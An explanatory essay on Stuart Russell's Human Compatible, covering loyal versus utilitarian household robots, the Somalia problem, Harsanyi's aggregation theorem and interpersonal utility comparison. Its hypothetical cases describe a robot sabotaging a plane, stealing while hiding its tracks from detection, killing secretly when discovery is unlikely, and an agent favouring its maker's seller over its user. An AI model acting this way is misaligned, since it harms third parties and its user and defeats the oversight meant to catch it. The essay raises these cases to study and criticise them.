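# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible on utilitarian AI and many people's preferences

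## Loyal AI and the Somalia problem: whom should a household robot serve?

*Human Compatible* is a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell argues that most AI systems pursue an objective fixed in advance, and that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage. On page 173 he proposes three principles for designing AI instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour, above all from the choices people make.

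Suppose a person could watch two films, each showing a whole future life she might lead, in enough detail to feel like living it. Her "preference" here means her choice between the two lives, and it covers everything she cares about, including other people. "Utility" is a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome.

Russell uses the example of Harriet, a human owner, and Robbie, her robot. His principles work rather well when they are the only two in the world. Robbie doesn't know exactly what Harriet wants, so he watches her, asks her, and lets her switch him off, because her reaching for the switch is good evidence that he is doing something wrong. He never has to weigh her wishes against anyone else's. Even in this easy case, Robbie may not match Harriet's wishes perfectly. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said in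 October 2026 that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean perfectly aligned machines, which he considers unattainable.

Chapter 9, "Complications: Us", brings in everybody else.

### A robot loyal to its owner

The simplest way for Robbie to deal with other people is to ignore them and count only his owner's preferences, which Russell calls loyal AI. He introduces it on page 215 with a comic dialogue. Robbie's owner, Harriet, has forgotten her twentieth wedding anniversary dinner at seven and has a meeting with the secretary-general at half past. Robbie tells her not to worry, because he has already used a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. He adds that the secretary-general sends apologies and will happily come to lunch tomorrow.

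The scheme serves Harriet well but harms people whose preferences Robbie does not count. Whether he avoids such harm depends entirely on her preferences. A scrupulous Harriet would hate the scheme, so Robbie would never carry it out. But if she doesn't care about strangers, he has no reason to leave their planes or bank accounts alone.

Russell thinks strict liability would fail to stop Robbie from harming others on Harriet's behalf. Under this rule, which some writers have proposed, Harriet (or Robbie's manufacturer) pays for any harm he does, whether or not she was at fault, much as a dog's owner pays in most American states when the dog bites a child. Robbie would then have a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble, but he could do so by hiding the harm. Suppose he can steal $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000. If the police catch one such theft in five, each theft costs Harriet $2,000 on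 average, so Robbie leaves the money alone. If he covers his tracks so well that they catch one in fifty, the average cost drops to $200 and stealing becomes profitable. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, since with one chance in ten thousand of being caught, it would have to exceed $10 million, which Harriet probably doesn't have. Russell treats this as a case of his loophole principle, which holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, humans will generally fail to write rules that stop it.

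Russell also treats it as a matter of taste whether Harriet or the manufacturer pays. The choice may matter more than that, because only the manufacturer can rewrite Robbie's objective. A company facing the bills for a million robots has some reason to stop making purely loyal ones. But that rather supports Russell's point, because the new robots would no longer be loyal in his sense.

Even if someone manages to prevent the outright crimes, a loyal Robbie whose owner, Harriet, is indifferent to others will still cut in line at the supermarket whenever he can. If he sees a passer-by have a heart attack on his way home, he will walk on because Harriet's ice cream is melting. This behavior is legal, and it is bearable from one rude person but not from millions of tireless robots. Russell imagines legislatures passing hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes. People mostly leave such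 loopholes alone because they understand the moral point behind the rule or aren't clever enough to find a way round it, but neither would restrain a loyal robot.

Legal scholars have since reached much the same worry through different arguments, though their claims are forecasts rather than measurements. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that lawmakers wrote existing law for humans and their organisations, and that conduct that is harmless from a person may be harmful from a system with superhuman speed or reach. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI given all the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally" would produce a flood of new hacks, some of them beyond human comprehension. If the prediction is right, Russell's picture of busy legislators is optimistic, because they can't close loopholes that nobody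 has noticed.

The worst case is a sadistic Harriet, who wants other people to suffer. A loyal Robbie would look for lawful or undetectable ways to hurt them, and would then have to report back so that she could enjoy it. Russell would give such preferences no weight. He concludes on page 217 that loyal AI is inadequate unless the robot also gives some consideration to other people's preferences.

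### Could other people's robots keep Robbie honest?

In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) criticizes this rejection. He says Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so Robbie will not easily steal, cut lines or exploit loopholes. Smart robot servants would then lead to no more cheating than smart human servants do.

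This argument has some merit, at least in commerce. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a shopping agent that tries to buy a rare book after two pricing algorithms have bid each other up to $24 million. The card company's software declines the sale because the price exceeds the customer's credit limit. Sellers and banks can also refuse all requests from an AI company whose agents cause too much trouble. These checks don't rely on the agent's good intentions, but they do require that the agent be traceable, and a Robbie that has learned to hide is harder to deal with than one that has made a silly purchase. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work against agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

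The larger problem is whom the watching robots serve. If they are also loyal to their owners, Bob's robot will stop Robbie from emptying Bob's account. But suppose Robbie finds a scheme that takes a thousandth of a unit of utility from each of a million people. Together they lose 1,000 units, yet tracing the scheme would save each victim at most 0.001. If tracing it uses up 0.01 units, no victim's robot will do it alone. The robots could share the work, which is presumably what Hanson means by coordination. They would then have to agree, though, on what counts as a violation and who pays for enforcement. That would be a kind of government, and it would protect only people with robots to represent them. Such policing also wouldn't help the man with the heart attack, since Robbie broke no rule by walking past him.

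So Hanson has a good answer to the bank thefts but a weak one to the rest. When he compares robots with human servants, he also assumes that servants behave decently because they fear other servants, which Russell denies.

### The robot that leaves for Somalia

Russell's favoured alternative to loyal AI is a utilitarian AI, which maximises the sum of people's utilities and weights everyone equally. On page 226 he imagines robots all over the world running suitably impartial software. Harriet comes home after a long day without lunch and asks Robbie for dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that he is leaving now, and that she should make her own dinner.

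Harriet may be proud of the robot, but she will also wonder why she spent a small fortune on it when its first significant act was to leave. Other buyers will foresee this, so nobody will buy or build such robots, and they will do no good in Somalia or anywhere else. Russell calls this the Somalia problem and says the whole utilitarian scheme depends on solving it.

Russell briefly suggests four solutions. Robbie could have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Society could compensate her when it wants his services. Robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once. Or entirely new economic relationships might emerge to handle billions of altruistic machines. The last is more a hope than a proposal, but the others can be quantified.

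Suppose dinner is worth 5 units of utility to Harriet, and Robbie's evening in Somalia is worth 500 to the people there. This assumes that her units and theirs measure the same thing, which economists have disputed since the 1870s. An impartial Robbie would go to Somalia, because 500 is greater than 5. To keep him at home by loyalty, his designers would have to give Harriet's utility more than 100 times the weight of a stranger's.

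But the weight applies to every choice Robbie makes, including those where Harriet gains by a stranger's loss. In those cases it lets him impose 100 units of harm on strangers for each unit she gains. Suppose delaying the plane is worth 5 units to Harriet and harms 200 passengers by 2 units each, 400 in all. With equal weights Robbie would not delay it, but with a weight of 101 on Harriet he compares 505 with 400 and does. Hanson remarked in 2020 that any extra weight on Harriet could induce Robbie to steal or cut lines for her. At a weight of 101 the effect is large, so the weight that solves the Somalia problem also brings back most of the problems with loyal AI.

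Tying a robot's loyalty to its purchase price is even stranger, because people who paid more could have their robots do more harm to strangers. No fixed weight solves the problem either. Even if Robbie gives Harriet's preferences 101 times the weight of a stranger's, he will still leave her to make her own dinner on a night when he could do 5,000 units of good in Somalia.

Compensating Harriet looks better. She loses 5 and strangers gain 500, so any payment she values at more than 5 leaves everyone better off except whoever pays it, and Robbie can still give everyone equal weight. But the need in Somalia does not end after one evening. If Robbie goes every night, the payment has to cover the full use of him, and he becomes an investment for Harriet rather than a servant. The people he helps can't afford that payment, so taxpayers in richer countries would have to make it, and they could already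 buy more help for Somalia than they do.

Coordination relies on diminishing returns. If the value of one more robot in Somalia starts at 500 and falls by 1 for every hundred that arrive, it will be down to 5 after 49,500 robots, and the next owner like Harriet will get her dinner. This helps somewhat in a world with billions of robots, but it doesn't help the first customers, who buy when robots are few and unmet need is greatest, and the industry can't start without them.

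### Separate rules for harming and for failing to help

The single weight is a problem because it treats Robbie's failure to help Somalia when he stays to cook the same as the harm he does to passengers when he delays their plane. Could his designers weigh the two differently?

Two commenters on Hanson's review disagree about this. One holds that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a big positive weight on helping them. The other replies that a utility function can treat departures from the status quo asymmetrically, provided that the machine has some concept of a status quo. The second commenter is right about the mathematics. In a plain weighted sum, a unit that a stranger loses counts the same as a unit he fails to gain. But if the designers first set a baseline, such as how things would go for each person if Robbie did nothing, they can weight losses below it differently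 from gains above it.

The robot could therefore count Harriet's utility and strangers' losses in full, and strangers' gains at one two-hundredth. The table compares this rule with the other designs in four cases. The figures for the queue and the heart attack are as arbitrary as the rest. Jumping the queue gives Harriet 0.1 units of utility and takes 1 in total from the people in it. Stopping for the man having a heart attack takes 1 in ice cream from her and gives him 10,000.

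| Case | Loyal robot | Equal weights | Harriet counts 101 times | Harms in full, help at 1/200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening in Somalia (Harriet −5, strangers +500) | stays | leaves | stays (505 against 500) | stays (5 against 2.5) |
| Delaying the plane (Harriet +5, strangers −400) | delays it | leaves it alone | delays it (505 against 400) | leaves it alone (5 against 400) |
| Jumping the queue (Harriet +0.1, strangers −1) | jumps | waits | jumps (10.1 against 1) | waits (0.1 against 1) |
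| Helping the sick man (Harriet −1, stranger +10,000) | walks on | stops | stops (101 against 10,000) | stops (1 against 50) |

Only the last column gives the answers that most people would want from a household robot. People judge one another by roughly the same standard. They accept that a neighbour may spend the evening cooking for his family while other people starve, but not that he may rob those people to pay for the meal.

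This rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Counting harms in full still lets Robbie take $50 from a rich man who would hardly miss it, if Harriet would enjoy it more, so the rule needs to weigh harm more heavily or protect property separately. The baseline for harm is also unclear. If Robbie spends every Monday for a year at a clinic in Somalia and then stops, he may have harmed the patients or only ceased to help them. The answer changes the calculation by a factor of 200, so by the loophole principle, a machine that gains when its acts count as withheld help rather than harm has a strong incentive to make them count that way. The rule also forgoes 495 units of good each evening that Robbie stays home, which an impartial design was meant to capture. A utilitarian can accept this loss only as a concession, on the grounds that a less impartial robot does more good if people will buy it and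 won't buy the impartial one.

### What people say they would buy or trust

The best-known evidence on whether anyone would buy an impartial machine is older than Russell's book and concerns self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys run in 2015 with 1,928 participants in all. In one survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save a greater number, and 50 for one that would protect them. People also said they were less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law required such cars to minimise deaths, with a median of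 21 with the requirement and 59 without it.

This closely resembles the Somalia problem in structure, since people approved of impartial machines for everyone but preferred a partial one for themselves. However, the survey was about hypothetical purchases, and dying in a crash is much worse than missing dinner. A median of 19 or 21 is also above zero, so "few would buy" is about the strongest claim the results support.

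More recently, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, who judged human and AI advisers on moral dilemmas. Some advisers favored the greatest total benefit and others followed moral rules. People trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, and trusted either kind less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, so a maker of impartial robots would have to overcome distrust from the start.

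Medical Economics, a trade magazine that covered the study, reports that the preference for rule-keeping advisers was strongest where the dilemma involved direct harm. Robbie harms nobody by skipping the cooking to fly to Somalia. The finding therefore supports a firm rule against hurting one person to benefit five, but it is much weaker evidence about how loyal he should be.

### How current assistants rank users and outsiders

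Developers of AI assistants have had to answer Russell's question in practice, and their published rules are close to the last column of the table. In the constitution it issued for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares the assistant to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect other people. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It also wants many limits on when Claude intervenes, unasked, to prevent harm from other sources.

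OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Rules against serious harm rank highest, and no user can override them. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also told its models not to try to benefit humanity directly unless somebody instructs them to. Under that rule, Robbie would stay home rather than leave on its own initiative to help people in Somalia. Neither company assigns numerical weights to these considerations, and both leave the weighing to the model's judgement, within some fixed prohibitions.

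The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, takes a similar approach and is much older. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that its duty of loyalty requires an agent to act within the relationship only for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent acts for. The principal's authority, though, never supersedes the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to build this limit into AI agents, so that they refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve their principals. They reason that agency law assumes agents stay bound by the law so that principals can't profit by pushing harm onto others, which is exactly the problem with the delayed plane. Unlike strict liability, which makes Harriet pay afterwards, the proposal limits what Robbie is willing to do, but it doesn't help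 with the supermarket queue.

Legal scholars have also considered the company that runs the robot, which Russell's story mostly leaves out. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the lower offer.

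## The case for adding up everyone's preferences

On pages 213 to 220 of *Human Compatible*, Russell explains why an impartial robot would be desirable, which is a separate question from whether anyone could sell one.

Russell argues that people build machines to bring about results, so they should prefer machines that bring about the results people want. This is consequentialism, the view that expected consequences determine which choices are right, applied to engineering. He sees little sense in a machine that obeys moral rules when the results would be very bad for humanity, at least while there is no evidence that machines are self-aware. He still thinks rules are useful for getting good results. A chess program wins more often with a catalogue of standard openings than by working out every move from scratch, and Robbie may likewise do more good by keeping his promises. If people feel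 strongly about a rule, their unhappiness when someone breaks it also counts as a consequence, though not infinitely.

Russell adds that machines have no rights of their own to weigh against a duty to help. He expects a robot to give up its existence to save human lives, though nobody expects an ordinary person to die for strangers. This answers the objection that utilitarianism requires too much of whoever does the helping. It doesn't answer objections on behalf of the people affected by the robot's actions, who still have rights, or on behalf of Harriet, who paid for the robot.

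Russell then needs to say what counts as a benefit. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, said it was happiness, and his pupil John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above the rest. Russell leaves this to each person. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy is that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The resulting theory, preference utilitarianism, avoids an old worry that machines built to maximise pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip, because hardly anyone who saw that life in full would choose it. Harsanyi recognised that short-term desires can conflict with a person's deeper preferences, and he excluded malicious preferences.

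Russell concludes that the machine should maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, equally weighted. His premises don't establish this, because Robbie could accept all of them and still devote himself to whoever is worst off. The philosopher Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham and Mill also said very little in defence of adding utilities. Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955, in a theorem that Russell relies on.

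### One machine for people who disagree

People often object that no single value system suits everybody. Russell replies that the machine only has to predict people's preferences, not adopt them. A robot in a vegetarian household won't cook meat there, but it will cook meat for the neighbors if they borrow it for a dinner party and want meat.

Russell gave a similar answer to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, who had argued that human values are too diverse to combine into one. Gardels printed the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that if an AI maximises the sum of utilities, an action that affects only Chinese people will reflect their values, and one that affects only Americans will reflect theirs. An action that affects both requires trade-offs, as it would if the United Nations made the choice.

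Note 28 of the book (p. 319) extends this to moral views. Suppose Robbie can give Alice and Bob 6 units each, or give Alice 10 and Bob 4. The unequal split has the larger total, 14 against 12. But if fifty neighbours dislike inequality and would each lose 0.1 units from seeing it, their losses reduce its total to 9, so Robbie chooses the equal split. Russell says his approach can therefore accommodate many moral theories without insisting that any of them is correct.

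That is true up to a point. A neighbour who believes in equality thinks the unequal split would be wrong even if nobody minded it, but Robbie counts it as bad only if someone minds. Adding up preferences is also a moral theory, and Robbie applies it even to people who reject it.

Russell told Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time, which puts an upper bound on the weight of such beliefs. Adding up preferences sets no such bound. If the victim loses 10,000 units and a million believers each gain 0.02, the believers' total gain of 20,000 outweighs the victim's loss. Russell has to add the right to life separately, or find grounds for ignoring what the believers want.

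### Bad consequences and stolen organs

Russell argues that objecting to consequentialism on the grounds that it would have undesirable consequences is incoherent, because those consequences would only show that someone had misapplied it (p. 218). For example, suppose Harriet wants to climb Everest. A foolish Robbie might carry her to the summit, but a well-designed one would see that she wants the challenge and would help with her equipment and training instead.

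This works for Everest, but many critics object to the acts that consequentialism permits rather than to the outcomes. Suppose Robbie can save five patients by killing a sixth person for his organs. A critic can consistently hold that five survivors are better than one and that Robbie must not kill the man. The victim has the same complaint whether a surgeon or a robot kills him, and the robot's designers can be guilty even if, as Russell might say, a machine without self-awareness can't be.

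The argument also leaves any particular formula open to criticism. Consequentialism alone doesn't settle how to rank outcomes, so someone can coherently object that a sum of utilities ranks them badly. Russell takes such objections seriously later in the chapter, when he discusses the utility monster.

Russell answers the organ theft case separately, writing on page 219 that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone on Earth, so a utilitarian wouldn't even consider it. That seems right if people know about the policy. But suppose each life is worth 10,000 units, so killing one person to save five gains 40,000, and news of the killing would take 0.01 units from each of eight billion people, or 80 million in all. By this sum, Robbie should take the organs if the chance of discovery is below one in 2,000, and otherwise leave the man alone. This is awkward for Russell, because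 his case against strict liability was that a capable robot will learn to act undetectably.

A preference utilitarian has a reply that Bentham lacked. People may prefer that such killings not happen, whether or not they hear of them. If eight billion people each give this a weight of a hundred-thousandth of a unit, the total is 80,000, and the secret theft is no longer worth it. Russell's two films show a person her own life, so they might leave out a murder in another city. But in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes preferences as ranging over "complete futures", which would include the murder. The man's safety would still depend on how many strangers cared. In an isolated town of a thousand people, the same concern would total 0.01 units against 40,000.

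A better reply is that designers choose one policy for millions of robots, and a policy of secret killing would be hard to keep secret. The designers would do more good by forbidding such killing outright. Russell can accept this, since he allows rules that have good effects, but Robbie must then obey the rule even when he calculates that breaking it would do more good.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A person who maximises expected utility can rank any two lotteries, and ranks them consistently. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both never changes how she ranks them, and she considers no outcome infinitely better or worse than another.

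Harsanyi assumed a fixed group of people who all rank lotteries in this way, and a group ranking that does so too. He added one axiom to connect them: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + b

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that expected utilities are linear in probabilities. If one lottery is worth 4 to Alice and another is worth 10, a coin toss between them is worth 7 to her. The same holds for Bob and for the group. If two lotteries give Alice equal expected utility, and also give Bob equal expected utility, both people are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. Group utility therefore depends only on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected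 utilities, weighted by the odds, and averages the group's utilities with the same weights. A function that always behaves this way is linear, so group utility is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the result with coin tosses and fruit, and a simplified version shows why the values add. Robbie can toss a coin to decide whether Alice and Bob both get a treat or neither does, or he can toss it to decide which of them gets one. Each has a half chance of a treat either way, so both are indifferent between the two tosses, and so is the group. If nobody getting a treat has value zero, half the value of both getting one equals half the value of only Alice getting one plus half the value of only Bob getting one. Doubling both sides shows that the value of both getting a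 treat is the sum of the two separate values.

An egalitarian will object that Alice and Bob always end up equal under the first coin toss and never do under the second. Greaves observes that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity axioms of this kind. So although Russell calls Harsanyi's postulates "fairly weak", they rule out a view that many people hold. Russell can appeal to his note 28, because if Alice and Bob dislike inequality, they won't be indifferent between the coin tosses. But that helps only when the people affected care about equality themselves.

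### What the theorem leaves out

The weights need not even be positive. Suppose the group's utility is Alice's minus Bob's. The group is indifferent whenever both of them are, so Harsanyi's axiom holds even though the group prefers Bob to be worse off. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives conditions that exclude this. If the group must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everybody does, no weight is negative. If it must also strictly prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

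Giving everyone equal weight requires further assumptions. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the group's choices stay the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until we put Alice's and Bob's utilities on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then derive equal weights from a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This is a moral assumption, and people who favour loyal robots would reject it.

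The economist Amartya Sen complained that the weights could also depend on the preferences. Harsanyi's result takes one set of utilities as given, so if Alice changes her mind about beaches, her weight could change too. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this by proving a version with the same weights for every possible set of utilities. It also requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two. A robot that is still learning what people want would need something like Mongin's version.

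Sen and another economist, John Weymark, also doubted that the theorem is about welfare. Its utilities come from how people rank gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose Alice is indifferent between a well-being of 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. Her utility could then be the square root of her well-being, which makes 25 worth 5 and 100 worth 10. If Bob is the same, their utilities add up to 10 both when they have 25 each and when one has 100 and the other has 0. The theorem's sum treats the two cases as equally good, even though total well-being is twice as high in the second. With utilities like these, the theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

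Greaves replies that the dispute is about words. Before economists had a theory of gambles, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be four times another, so Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles. Russell needs this defence less than Harsanyi did, since Russell's machines are supposed to satisfy preferences, whether or not these measure well-being. But he has to accept that people's wariness of risk will partly determine how much inequality Robbie allows.

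### When people believe different things

Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to assign the same probabilities to events, which Russell calls a crucial unstated assumption (p. 221). In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what happens without that assumption.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20, all of it at 30 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Sharing the cake equally gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

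A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, then once the cake arrives the robot compares 30*r* for giving it to Alice, 20 for sharing it and 30(1 − *r*) for giving it to Bob. It shares the cake if *r* is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise always gives it to Alice if *r* is higher or to Bob if *r* is lower. At either boundary two of these options tie, but the robot still can't give both Alice and Bob an expected 27.

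Suppose the weights start at one half each and the robot judges the whole plan in advance, using each person's own probabilities. It can choose separately for each colour. Its choice for a red cake adds ½ × 0.9 × Alice's utility plus ½ × 0.1 × Bob's to the plan's score. Giving Alice everything scores 13.5, sharing scores 10 and giving Bob everything scores 1.5. A red cake in effect changes the weights from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour. In general, the robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If everyone has the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the relative weights don't change and Harsanyi's formula applies.

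If the robot divides ten cakes, Alice and Bob stick to their odds for each one, and all ten are red, Alice ends up with about 3.5 billion times Bob's weight. Russell admits that the rule sounds inegalitarian. Given enough time, a robot that followed it would largely stop serving people who started out badly informed.

The economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious, because the parties agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. The two expected utilities of 27 add up to 54, but no division of the cake yields more than 40. If the true chance of red is *p*, the bet gives Alice 30*p* on average, which is more than 20 only if *p* is above two thirds, and it gives Bob 30(1 − *p*), which is more than 20 only if *p* is below one third. So at least one of them is always making a mistake. Greaves writes that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont held that individuals are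 sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

This objection seems right for a robot that is meant to benefit people. If Robbie knows more about cakes than they do, he should tell them, and if they still disagree, he should probably share the cake between them. Critch and Russell have a better case when the parties are bargaining over whether to build a machine at all. They have in mind two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. Each nation will join only if it expects to gain by its own judgment, and the two may not agree without a bet.

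### Negotiated standards instead of a sum

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects adding up preferences as the goal for AI, partly for practical reasons. If developers pool many people's judgements with equal weight, and most of those people don't notice a form of discrimination, the system will learn to miss it too. Working out the best plan for all of humanity is also computationally intractable, much as central planning was.

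Their political objection is that no company or government able to build an impartial planner has an incentive to do so, and that such a powerful planner could end up imposing its creators' values. They also doubt Harsanyi's premises. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent, since a slightly higher income under the dictatorship wouldn't settle the choice. No single utility number can represent that person's preferences, so the premises already fail for one individual, before different people's preferences are added together.

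Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using many AI systems, each following standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. Where actual agreement is impossible, designers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept. The approach is contractualist, meaning the standards get their authority from fair agreement rather than from the total good they produce.

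Russell could answer some of these objections. He never proposed adding up raters' answers, which he treats only as evidence of what people prefer. A machine that can't compute the best plan can follow good rules, as his chess program does. Negotiation favours people with something to offer, so people in Somalia might do badly. To decide which hypothetical agreement is fair, designers would have to predict what each party wants and judge how much each may reasonably give up, which comes close to weighing preferences again.

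He has less to say about incomplete preferences. Robbie could leave such choices to the person concerned, but that doesn't help when his action affects a thousand people who can't rank the options. The political objection is also strong, and the Somalia problem is a small version of it. In 2022 Russell still listed decisions that affect more than one person among the open research problems.

### Populations of different sizes

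Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of people, so it gives no guidance when a choice affects who will exist. With a fixed population it makes no difference whether Robbie maximises total or average utility, but when the population can change, the two goals can lead to opposite choices. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick favoured the population size with the greatest total happiness. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that this goal can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which he named the Repugnant Conclusion. If a thousand people have 100 units of utility each, and the population repeatedly doubles while each person loses a tenth of their utility, the total rises by 80 percent every time. After thirty rounds there are about a trillion people with about 4 units each, and further rounds keep raising the total while lowering each person's utility. Maximising the average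 avoids this, but it can favour a tiny population of very happy people. Russell suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing, but he offers none. He thinks the question is urgent because people may soon ask machines for climate policies that limit or reduce the population (p. 225).

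## Comparing one person's utility with another's

Robbie can add up people's utilities only if they are measured on the same scale, and people's choices don't provide a common scale. On page 223 of *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates this with pinpricks and lollipops. If a pinprick is worth −1 to Alice and a lollipop +1, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. If the values are −1,000 and +1,000, she will do the same, because multiplying both values by 1,000 doesn't change how they compare.

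The factor matters when Robbie has to choose between Alice and Bob. Suppose Robbie has one lollipop to give away, and it is worth 10 to Bob. Robbie should give it to Bob if it is worth 1 to Alice, and to Alice if it is worth 1,000 to her, but he can't work out which is true from any choice she has made. Russell adds that a humanoid automaton could behave just as Alice does while feeling nothing.

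The British economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another, and no one would ever discover the difference. He concluded that "no common denominator of feeling is possible". The American economist Kenneth Arrow founded modern social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

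Russell treats Jevons's and Arrow's points as the same difficulty, but they have different consequences for Robbie. Jevons's thousandfold difference would be a real fact that nobody can observe, though Robbie could still make reasonable guesses about it, as he does about other hidden things. If Arrow is right, there is no such fact, so no amount of data would help.

Arrow's view seems too strong for feelings. A mother who gives the last painkiller to the child with a broken arm rather than the one with a scraped knee is comparing two people's pain, and it is hard to believe that this comparison is meaningless. His view is more convincing for preferences. If a preference is only what someone would choose, then multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number changes nothing about their preferences, because it never changes their choices. Russell's replies therefore rely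 heavily on experiences such as enjoyment, although people also have strong preferences about things they will never experience, such as how their grandchildren fare after their own deaths.

### The utility monster

Even if Robbie could compare utilities, adding them up might have terrible results. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising the sum of utilities seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

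Suppose Robbie has 100 units of food for 100 people. For 99 of them, *x* units of food are worth √*x* units of utility, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. For the last person, *x* units of food are worth *k*√*x*. Total utility is highest when a little more food would add the same utility whoever received it, so the last person gets *k*² times as much as each of the others.

| *k* | Food for the last person | Food for each other person | Highest total utility | Total with equal shares |
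|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 101.5 | 101 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 0.50 | 141.1 | 109 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 1,004.9 | 199 |

If one man's *k* is 10, the others give up half their food to him, but if it is 2, they give up very little. So it matters whether Russell is right in his guess, on page 224, that people's scales typically don't differ by very large factors. If he is, Robbie could ignore the differences and lose little. Dividing the food equally lowers total utility by half a percent when one person has a *k* of 2, and by about 5 percent when half the people do.

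The result also depends on how quickly the benefits of food diminish. If utility rose with the logarithm of food, a monster with a *k* of 10 would get only 9.2 units. If the benefits didn't diminish, someone with a *k* of 1.01 would get all the food.

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, objected that for Nozick's utility monster to deserve all of mankind's resources, his life would have to be millions of times as worth living as other people's. Parfit thought nobody could imagine such a life even dimly, and that a case nobody can imagine can't test a moral principle.

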